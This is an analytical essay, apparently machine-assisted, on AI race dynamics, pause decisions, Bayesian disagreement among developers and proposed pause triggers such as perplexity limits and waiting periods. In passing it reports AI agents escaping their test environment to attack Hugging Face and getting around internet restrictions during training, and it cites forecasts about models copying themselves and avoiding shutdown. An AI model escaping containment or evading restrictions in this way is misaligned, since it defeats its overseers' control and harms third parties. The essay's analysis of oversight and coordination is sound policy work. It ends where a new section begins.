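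Anthropic had retreated from a commitment before. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define a fourth level of risk, with tests to give warning of it, before the company reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but hadn't worked out the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated.

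Both companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026, each on its own. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run.

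Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists self-interested explanations for the summer's caution. The companies may have wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or save scarce computing power. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, which supports a safety motive, but an incident also gives a company legal and commercial reasons to stop. The pauses therefore don't show that OpenAI would give up its position in the race over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

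On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and do more alignment work first. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

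Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But the newsletter also found the delay listed as a risk to investors in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Because a false statement there would expose the company to legal action, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. That legal risk also makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, and the filing shows that Anthropic made the decision at least a month before publicly taking credit for it.

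Rivals kept releasing models during these pauses, and so did Anthropic. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the month Anthropic had planned to start its run. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranks the model third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests.

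These releases show that one company's pause didn't stop the others from releasing products. They are poor evidence of how rivals responded, because companies train models well before they release them. A rival that decided in December to match Anthropic's delay would still have had finished models to sell. Finding out whether any rival delayed too would require knowing when the other companies started their next training runs, and companies usually keep those dates secret.

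The 2026 delays also count against one premise of the case for staying, that a developer which slows down alone soon loses its influence. Anthropic delayed Mythos by about four months, yet in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. It could evidently slow down by months without losing its standing, though no developer has tested a year-long delay.

### The case for leaving

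Jacob Coxon rejected the argument for staying when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic did, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. His words, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), describe the saviour premium almost exactly and contradict Amodei's account of the company's strategy. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic's staff have different reasons for being there.

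Coxon called the strategy a "hubristic gamble" that a company shouldn't take without far greater certainty that no safer path exists, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs easier to reach, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

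Coxon's demand for certainty changes the result of the comparison between influence and competition. In the earlier example, staying helped if the extra competition added less than 4 points of risk. Suppose a developer thinks the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 6 points. It expects to lower the risk by half a point on average, so it stays. But there is a 40% chance that it is making matters worse, and it imposes that chance on people who never agreed to it. Someone who accepts Coxon's standard would want better odds before continuing. The difficulty with this standard is that leaving is also a gamble, since it raises the risk for the same people if the extra competition adds less than 4 points.

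Replies from inside Anthropic mostly accepted Coxon's description. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two of its researchers, called it "broadly accurate". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger was also replying to Coxon when he admitted the company had no plan yet. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

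paddo replied that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei shared the diagnosis and kept building. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made the same complaint more precisely. The only step Anthropic had committed to taking alone was to let outsiders watch it, and any real slowing depended on others. That was a fair reading in September. The delay disclosed in October partly answers it, since Anthropic did then slow down without waiting for its rivals, though by weeks and on its own terms.

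Coxon may not be the best source on Anthropic's thinking. He had spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI and, by one account that paddo cites, had joined Anthropic only in July. He worked on pre-training rather than safety. His colleagues' confirmation is stronger evidence than his own account because they had watched the company for longer and had more to lose by agreeing with him.

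A researcher who leaves gives up influence inside the company but may gain some outside it. Coxon accepted that his departure would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, complained in his May 2024 resignation post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about 6 million people saw it. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Any effect Coxon had on policy is harder to document. Senator Bernie Sanders promised the next day to introduce a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he was already drafting one.

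Leike's departure is some evidence for staying. After he and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, the company disbanded their team, so the worried researchers who remained no longer had an organised way to raise their concerns. But Leike resigned because he thought the company was already giving safety too little weight. If he was right, he had little influence there, and his departure mattered less than the end of the team suggests.

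## Whether shared evidence brings risk estimates together

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but made opposite choices about working at Anthropic. Rival companies more often disagree about the danger itself, and an obvious remedy is for them to compare evidence.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to favour this remedy. If two rational people start from the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if neither person has seen the other's evidence.

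Suppose two developers both start with a 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and each privately runs a test whose result triples their estimate of the odds, raising the probability to 13.6%. When they exchange estimates, each can infer that the other also saw a result that tripled the odds. Both therefore triple their odds again and end at 32%, far above the 13.6% that each reported, because two alarming tests are stronger evidence than one. This assumes that each knows the other's test was independent. If both had run the same test, they should stay at 13.6%.

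When priors differ, a developer cannot infer a rival's evidence from its risk estimate. A rival that reports 13.6% may have started at 5% and seen something alarming, or started at 13.6% and seen nothing. Bostrom and colleagues consider Aumann's result as a possible solution to the unilateralist's curse, since agents who all made the same estimate would have no outlier among them. But they question the assumption of a shared prior, and note that making honest estimates common knowledge can be as hard as sharing the data.

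Sharing a prior isn't quite enough either. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, examines four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but doesn't state in the theorem. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Another is that they have common knowledge that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Executives who suspect one another of motivated reasoning don't meet this second assumption.

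### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose an optimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. Both then see a test result that is 10 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 10). The optimist's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and the pessimist's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, about 71%.

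| Likelihood ratio | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| 100 | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% | 9 |

The two developers agree completely about what the result means, yet an alarming result more than triples the gap between their risk estimates. The estimates come close together again only when the evidence of danger is overwhelming. It takes much less evidence to bring them together when that evidence is reassuring, because both estimates fall towards zero.

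Before running a test, the optimist and the pessimist can still both expect it to narrow the gap between their estimates. Suppose the test gives a warning for 90% of dangerous systems and 9% of safe ones. If it gives no warning, the estimates fall to 0.1% and 2.7%. When each weights the two outcomes by how likely they think they are, the optimist expects a gap of about 8 points after the test and the pessimist expects about 18, both below the original 19. All of this expected narrowing comes from the case where the test gives no warning.

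### When people disagree about what the evidence means

In standard theory, differences in priors eventually stop mattering with enough shared evidence, provided everyone knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that the differences can persist if people are even slightly unsure of those probabilities.

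Their simplest example can be applied to AI using invented figures. Two developers watch a very long series of tests. The first expects 70% of the tests to show alarming behaviour if the technology is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. The second expects 75% and 25%. Each also sees a tiny chance that the tests measure nothing relevant, in which case any percentage of them could show alarming behaviour. The first developer initially puts the probability that the technology is dangerous at one third, and the second puts it at two thirds.

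If 75% of the tests are alarming, the second developer becomes almost certain of the danger. The first developer expected either 70% or 30% to be alarming, so it decides that the tests are uninformative and keeps its estimate at one third. The gap between their estimates doubles from 33 to 67 percentage points. No other percentage of alarming tests would bring the gap much below 33 points. Before the tests begin, each developer is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and the other will not.

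The example relies on each developer expecting a very precise percentage. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, more generally, whether disagreement lasts depends on how people treat results far from what they expected. In one family of cases, disagreement lasts if the probability of surprises falls slowly as they get larger, but not if it falls as fast as in a bell curve.

People sometimes discount evidence because there is too much of it. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site in a country would suggest faulty measurements. Similarly, if every model failed a test for deception, a worried researcher might conclude that all the models deceive people, while a sceptic might conclude that the test is broken.

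Sharing evidence can still be useful. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when people are nearly sure what the results mean, their estimates stay close together for a long period before drifting apart again. AI developers have seen few serious incidents, so most of that period may still be ahead of them.

### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute directly tested whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records of short-term prediction. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that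 AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much, even though they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged with one another properly, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls.

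All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. This small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments.

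The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, mostly by 2030. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of participants whose disagreement it affected by the median amount, the estimates were:

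| Finding by 2030 | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap is about 21.5 points when each outcome is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, so answering one of the study's best questions would remove only about 5% of the disagreement on average. As in the invented test, the gap narrows after good news and widens after bad news.

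The question that would widen disagreement most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their risk estimates. One worried participant put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers said so, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with this participant put the risk at one in a billion and wouldn't change that estimate in either case.

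Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if people a group trusts changed their minds, that would suggest new evidence had appeared. This implies that a warning from a rival's safety team may persuade fewer people at an AI developer than the same warning from one of the developer's own optimists.

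Participants didn't always agree on whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. Some of the worried group thought it would be mildly good news if METR discovered dangerous abilities by 2030, because that would show that testing worked. The group was also inconsistent about deadly accidents. In ten-minute forecasts, their median estimate after two AI incidents with rising death tolls was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their starting estimate. Tan doubted that a warning shot would change developers' behaviour, and these answers suggest that it might not even raise risk estimates.

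Much of the disagreement was about expectations that no test before 2030 could settle. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics expected that around 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the worried group expected this around 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

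The study had only 22 participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues chose because they disagreed. None of them was deciding whether to start a training run, so the study is weak evidence about how executives would respond. Still, small shifts are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% described someone changing their beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

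### How the forecasts have fared

If experts had predicted events much better than superforecasters, or the reverse, the less accurate group would have a reason to defer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so one group could still have understood AI better.

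The experts had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but a forecaster who is wrong about progress in mathematics can still be right about extinction risk. The 2023 sceptics expected their median risk estimate to rise only from 0.10% to 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. If those sceptics predicted their own reactions correctly, news of this kind would hardly affect their estimates.

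The institute's 2026 survey gives no clear sign that experts have become more alarmed. Its median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, both below the 12% that the median AI expert gave in 2022 for a catastrophe of similar size. The comparison is rough because different people answered differently worded questions.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

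In July 2026 the whole industry learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their intended environment during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. If shared evidence brings views together, industry leaders should have been closer to agreement by the autumn.

Altman and Amodei both changed their public positions to support slower development, and Amodei cited the attack as a reason. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. According to Axios, he wrote that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Zuckerberg, Huang and Bessent still opposed a slowdown.

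Huang's case resembles that of the 2023 sceptics. Axios reported that he had openly invoked the arrival of AGI, so he accepted the evidence about capability, but he still regarded the fears as a distraction. He and Amodei may have read the attack differently. Suppose one observer, whose risk estimate is 15%, thinks such an attack is twice as likely if AI is hard to control than if it is not. Another, whose estimate is 5%, finds it slightly reassuring that people discovered and stopped the attack, and assigns the episode a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The first estimate rises to 26% and the second falls to 4%, which widens the gap from 10 to 22 percentage points.

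Bessent's position is easier to explain by politics. He argued that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". That is a claim about the consequences of losing, so a higher estimate of the danger would not refute it. Zuckerberg and Huang had commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown, but they might have opposed one anyway.

The attack alone doesn't explain the changes that occurred. ABC News links the September consensus to Coxon's resignation, about two months after the attack. In the same few weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, and said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay is better evidence of a change of mind than a statement would be, because it can be costly, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

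None of these leaders published estimates of the same event before and after July, so nobody can tell how far their risk estimates moved. Amodei changed his mind mostly about how useful extra time would be. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure a change in estimates more cleanly by asking the same panel members the same precise questions they answered in May and June, just before the attack.

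### What developers can share

The strongest warnings in 2026 came from people who had worked closely with the models. Pachocki's concern about monitoring, for example, came from OpenAI's work on reading its models' reasoning. To that extent, developers disagreed because they had different information, and they can reduce the disagreement by sharing it.

Developers could test one another's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Such exchanges would do more to settle disagreements if developers wrote down beforehand how likely they thought each result would be if the model were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. Neither optimists nor pessimists could then dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards as uninformative. However, exchanges limited to released models leave out the internal models that, according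 to Mills, many employees at both companies thought too unsafe to release.

Incident reports would provide some of that evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. "Right now we don't have one", Ball told Axios, adding that OpenAI was not alone in this. Without a policy, rivals can learn from the incidents a company discloses, but they learn little when it discloses none. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 80% if AI is hard to control and 20% if it isn't. If companies report every incident, an observer who sees a 20% chance that AI is hard to control should lower that estimate to 6% after a year without reports. If companies report only half of incidents, the observer should lower it only to 14%. Reliable reporting therefore also helps a company whose models are safe, because it gives outsiders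 more reason to believe they are.

Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told reporters that the AI industry could judge success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash. Airlines can use that standard partly because investigators publish the causes of accidents.

Embedded evaluators might see problems that a company would rather not report. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Outsiders have already learned from METR's work inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rivals would probably also trust an evaluator's word more than the company's own, since every developer gains when a competitor gets scared and pauses.

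Secrecy limits all of these methods. A detailed account of how agents broke into a company could help the next attacker, and a safety test that reveals an AI system's capabilities could intensify the race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. As a compromise, evaluators could publish their conclusions and withhold the details. Rivals would then know an evaluator's estimate but not the evidence behind it, as in the situation Aumann described, and could learn from the estimate only if they knew the evaluator's prior. Without the details, an evaluator known for pessimism would persuade few optimists.

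### Whether the estimates have to meet

In the earlier game, two developers estimated the risk at 8% and 12.5%, and a joint pause was impossible because the lower estimate was under 10%. If both now read a report with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, their estimates rise to about 10.2% and 15.7%. The gap between them widens from 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points, yet a joint pause becomes the only stable outcome. The pessimist pauses whatever its rival does, and the optimist prefers to pause once it knows this.

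Evidence that brings risk estimates closer together can also end a pause. In that game, developers who put the risk at 11% and 13% both pause. A reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of one half would lower their estimates to 5.8% and 7.0%, and both would race.

A joint pause therefore doesn't require developers' estimates to converge, but each estimate has to be above that developer's own risk threshold. The most optimistic developer is usually the hardest to persuade. If the threshold is 10%, an optimist at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 11. Evidence that strong would raise a pessimist's estimate from 20% to about 73%. A sceptic at 0.1% needs a ratio of more than 100. None of the events that the 2023 participants considered would have raised the median sceptic's estimate even to 2%.

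A lower threshold can put people on the same side without new evidence. One of the 2023 sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both figures "easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". The median sceptic had put the chance of deaths on that scale by 2100 at 1%, and the median worried participant had put it at 32%. If such a catastrophe is 199 times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 0.5% and both estimates are above it. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and only the worried participant's estimate is above it.

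Those estimates cover the rest of the century, though, so two developers who agree that the overall risk is too high may still disagree about whether the next training run's risk is over the threshold.

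## Pause triggers that rest on tests instead of agreed estimates

Developers who cannot agree on the risk of the next training run may still agree on what to do if a test gives a certain result. An observable trigger is a test result or measurement, fixed in advance, at which every developer in the agreement must pause, whatever its own risk estimate. Because they settle the rule before anyone knows the result, each developer can accept it for its own reasons.

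### A worked example

Suppose an optimist puts the risk of a planned run at 2% and a pessimist puts it at 30%. Both have a risk threshold of 10%, so without further evidence the optimist goes ahead and the pessimist holds back. They find a test that flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. The table compares it with a weaker test, which flags 50% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones.

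| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2% | 30% |
| Strong test gives a warning | 25% | 87% |
| Strong test gives no warning | 0.4% | 8% |
| Weak test gives a warning | 5% | 52% |
| Weak test gives no warning | 1% | 21% |

After the strong test, the two developers still have very different estimates, but they make the same decision, because a warning puts both estimates above 10% and no warning puts both below it. The weak test changes neither developer's decision, because the optimist still wants to go ahead after a warning and the pessimist still wants to hold back without one.

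The further apart the developers' initial estimates are, the better the test must be. A 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The optimist starts at odds of 1 to 49, so a warning must be at least 5.4 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one to raise the optimist's estimate to the threshold. The pessimist starts at 3 to 7, so the absence of a warning must be at least 3.9 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one to lower the pessimist's estimate to the threshold.

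The optimist expects to give up little by signing because it sees only a 6.5% chance that the strong test will give a warning. The pessimist puts that chance at 27.5%, about four times as high, so it values the agreement more. Under the agreement, each developer also knows that the other has seen the same result and promised the same response, which matters when each would pause only if its rival did.

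A trigger can bind even a developer that the test would not persuade to stop. With b = 1 and L = 9, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% expects a value of 0.99 from the run. Promising to stop after a warning from the strong test lowers this expected value by 0.04, or about 4%. But if the warning comes, the sceptic's risk estimate rises only to 1.6%, and stopping means giving up an expected 0.84. The sceptic would then have a reason to break its promise, so the promise's value depends on who can enforce it.

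Both developers also have to accept the test's error rates. If the optimist thinks the strong test gives a warning for 20% of safe systems instead of 5%, a warning raises the optimist's estimate only to 7.5%, and the optimist wants to go ahead. Nobody can measure the 80% figure directly, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers can try a test on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but a sceptic may doubt that those models resemble the real danger.

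### From if-then commitments to GPT-6 Astra

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It tied the pause to a level of capability but gave no way to measure it. The safety frameworks that companies began to publish that year rely on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

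Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that these commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defended them because research on AI risk might take decades to mature. A company could treat an early commitment like the first version of a product, testing it and fixing problems as they appeared. He suggested that critics judge a commitment less by its rigour than by how often the company revised it and whether the company resolved the questions it had left open.

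That advice is sensible for a company managing its own risk, but less suited to a pause trigger shared by rivals. A promise to pause constrains the more optimistic developer only if that developer cannot rewrite the test once it sees how its own model will score. Anthropic showed how much a company can revise its own commitment when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into levels of danger in areas such as cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. According to Axios,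 OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Reaching the Critical level therefore led to restricted access, and the release went ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI did stop training Astra for a little more than two weeks before the limited release. But that pause followed both the attack on Hugging Face and the August warning, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed.

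The case is still evidence that a threshold can cost a company revenue, since OpenAI withheld abilities that some customers would have paid for. It is weaker evidence that triggers can settle disagreements between developers, because OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and none of its rivals had to do anything in response.

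A published risk level is less useful if no action depends on it. The Indian Express reports that in August Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" for the danger that its models would go off the rails. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept that wording and still disagree about whether to go ahead with the next training run.

### A shared limit on perplexity

In November 2026 both companies proposed rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's leaders wanted capability tiers. Before moving up a tier, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the next tier's risks, and it would start by showing that people could see and understand what its models were doing. According to UA.News, Amodei preferred to ban companies from training or deploying models above a set capability without matching safeguards, rather than limit computing power. Both schemes need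 a way to measure capability.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, offered one on 22 November. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and

perplexity = e^(average loss).

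A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, perplexity cannot fall below 1.

Perplexity can't be below 1, so OpenAI's figures, which run from 0.99 down to below 0.8, must be log-perplexities, as Pachocki describes them. Some news reports dropped the "log". Under30CEO, for example, presented 0.99 and 0.91 as perplexities. The table converts the figures on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms. The capabilities come from the list in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

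| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the bottom row. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Altman backed the idea, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to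 Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date.

This limit differs from the test in the worked example because a low loss is not a sign that a model is dangerous, and every developer that keeps improving its models will eventually reach the limit. An optimist can't count on the trigger never firing, but it might still sign if it expects to reach the monitoring milestone quickly. Suppose the optimist expects that to take two months and the pessimist expects it to take two years. The optimist then sees a short delay and the pessimist sees a pause as long as the problem requires, and neither has to state a risk estimate.

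Developers could reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

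The recent rate is based on less than a year of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

The strongest argument for the limit is that it covers abilities nobody has thought of. A company that tests only for hacking and bioweapons will miss other dangers, whereas a model that predicts text better will probably be better at many things at once. The limit's weakness is that models can improve a great deal without their score changing. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI improved its models mainly by training them further after the prediction stage, above all to reason at length. If the labs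 had adopted the pause of the 2023 letter and used log-perplexity to decide what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI could have built GPT-5.2 while barely breaking the pause.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. He argued that a complete pacing system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

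Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this particular difference.

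Companies would still have to agree on which text to test their models on. OpenAI's sample comes from its private code, so a rival can't test its own model on that sample unless OpenAI shares it, and the rival could then train on it. An outside evaluator could keep a sample secret and test every company's models on it.

Equal steps in loss also do not correspond to equal steps in ability. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Text contains some true randomness, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. Near that minimum, a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in intelligence. Limits at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 would be evenly spaced, but the last step could be far more dangerous than the one before.

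### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

Under Amodei's proposal, as UA.News describes it, a company that had trained a significantly more powerful model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The wait would not depend on a risk estimate or a test for danger. A government agency could extend it, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version for itself.

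A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose a company needs W days to build its next model with the help of its existing models, and that the new model would make the work s times as fast. Without a wait, the next model takes W/s days. With a wait of w days, the company works at the old speed for w days and at the new speed after that, so it takes

w + (W − w)/s days.

The wait therefore adds w(1 − 1/s) days if the company could not have finished during the wait. The table uses W = 180 and takes 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

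| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 164 days | 165 days | 170 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 128 days |
| 5 times | 36 days | 47 days | 96 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 86 days |

A developer that thinks AI contributes little to AI research expects the 75-day wait to delay each model by about a week, while one that fears a tenfold speed-up expects it to make the time between models nearly five times as long. Both can sign without settling who is right, because the delay the wait adds depends on how much AI actually speeds up research. In this respect, the wait is more like the strong test in the worked example than the perplexity limit is.

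ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts limits on how companies develop AI as pacing, but not delays in releasing finished models, because a company's capabilities keep growing during the delay. By that standard, Amodei's wait is a form of pacing, but the restrictions on Astra's release were not.

The waiting period ends on schedule, even if no one has found the model safe, unless the agency extends it. A decision to extend it would reopen the argument about risk. The rule also applies only to a "significantly more powerful" model, so someone still has to measure capability.

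The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the company decide for itself which work counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check the records of what the model did during those two weeks, but would still need a definition of safety work.

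### How a trigger can fail

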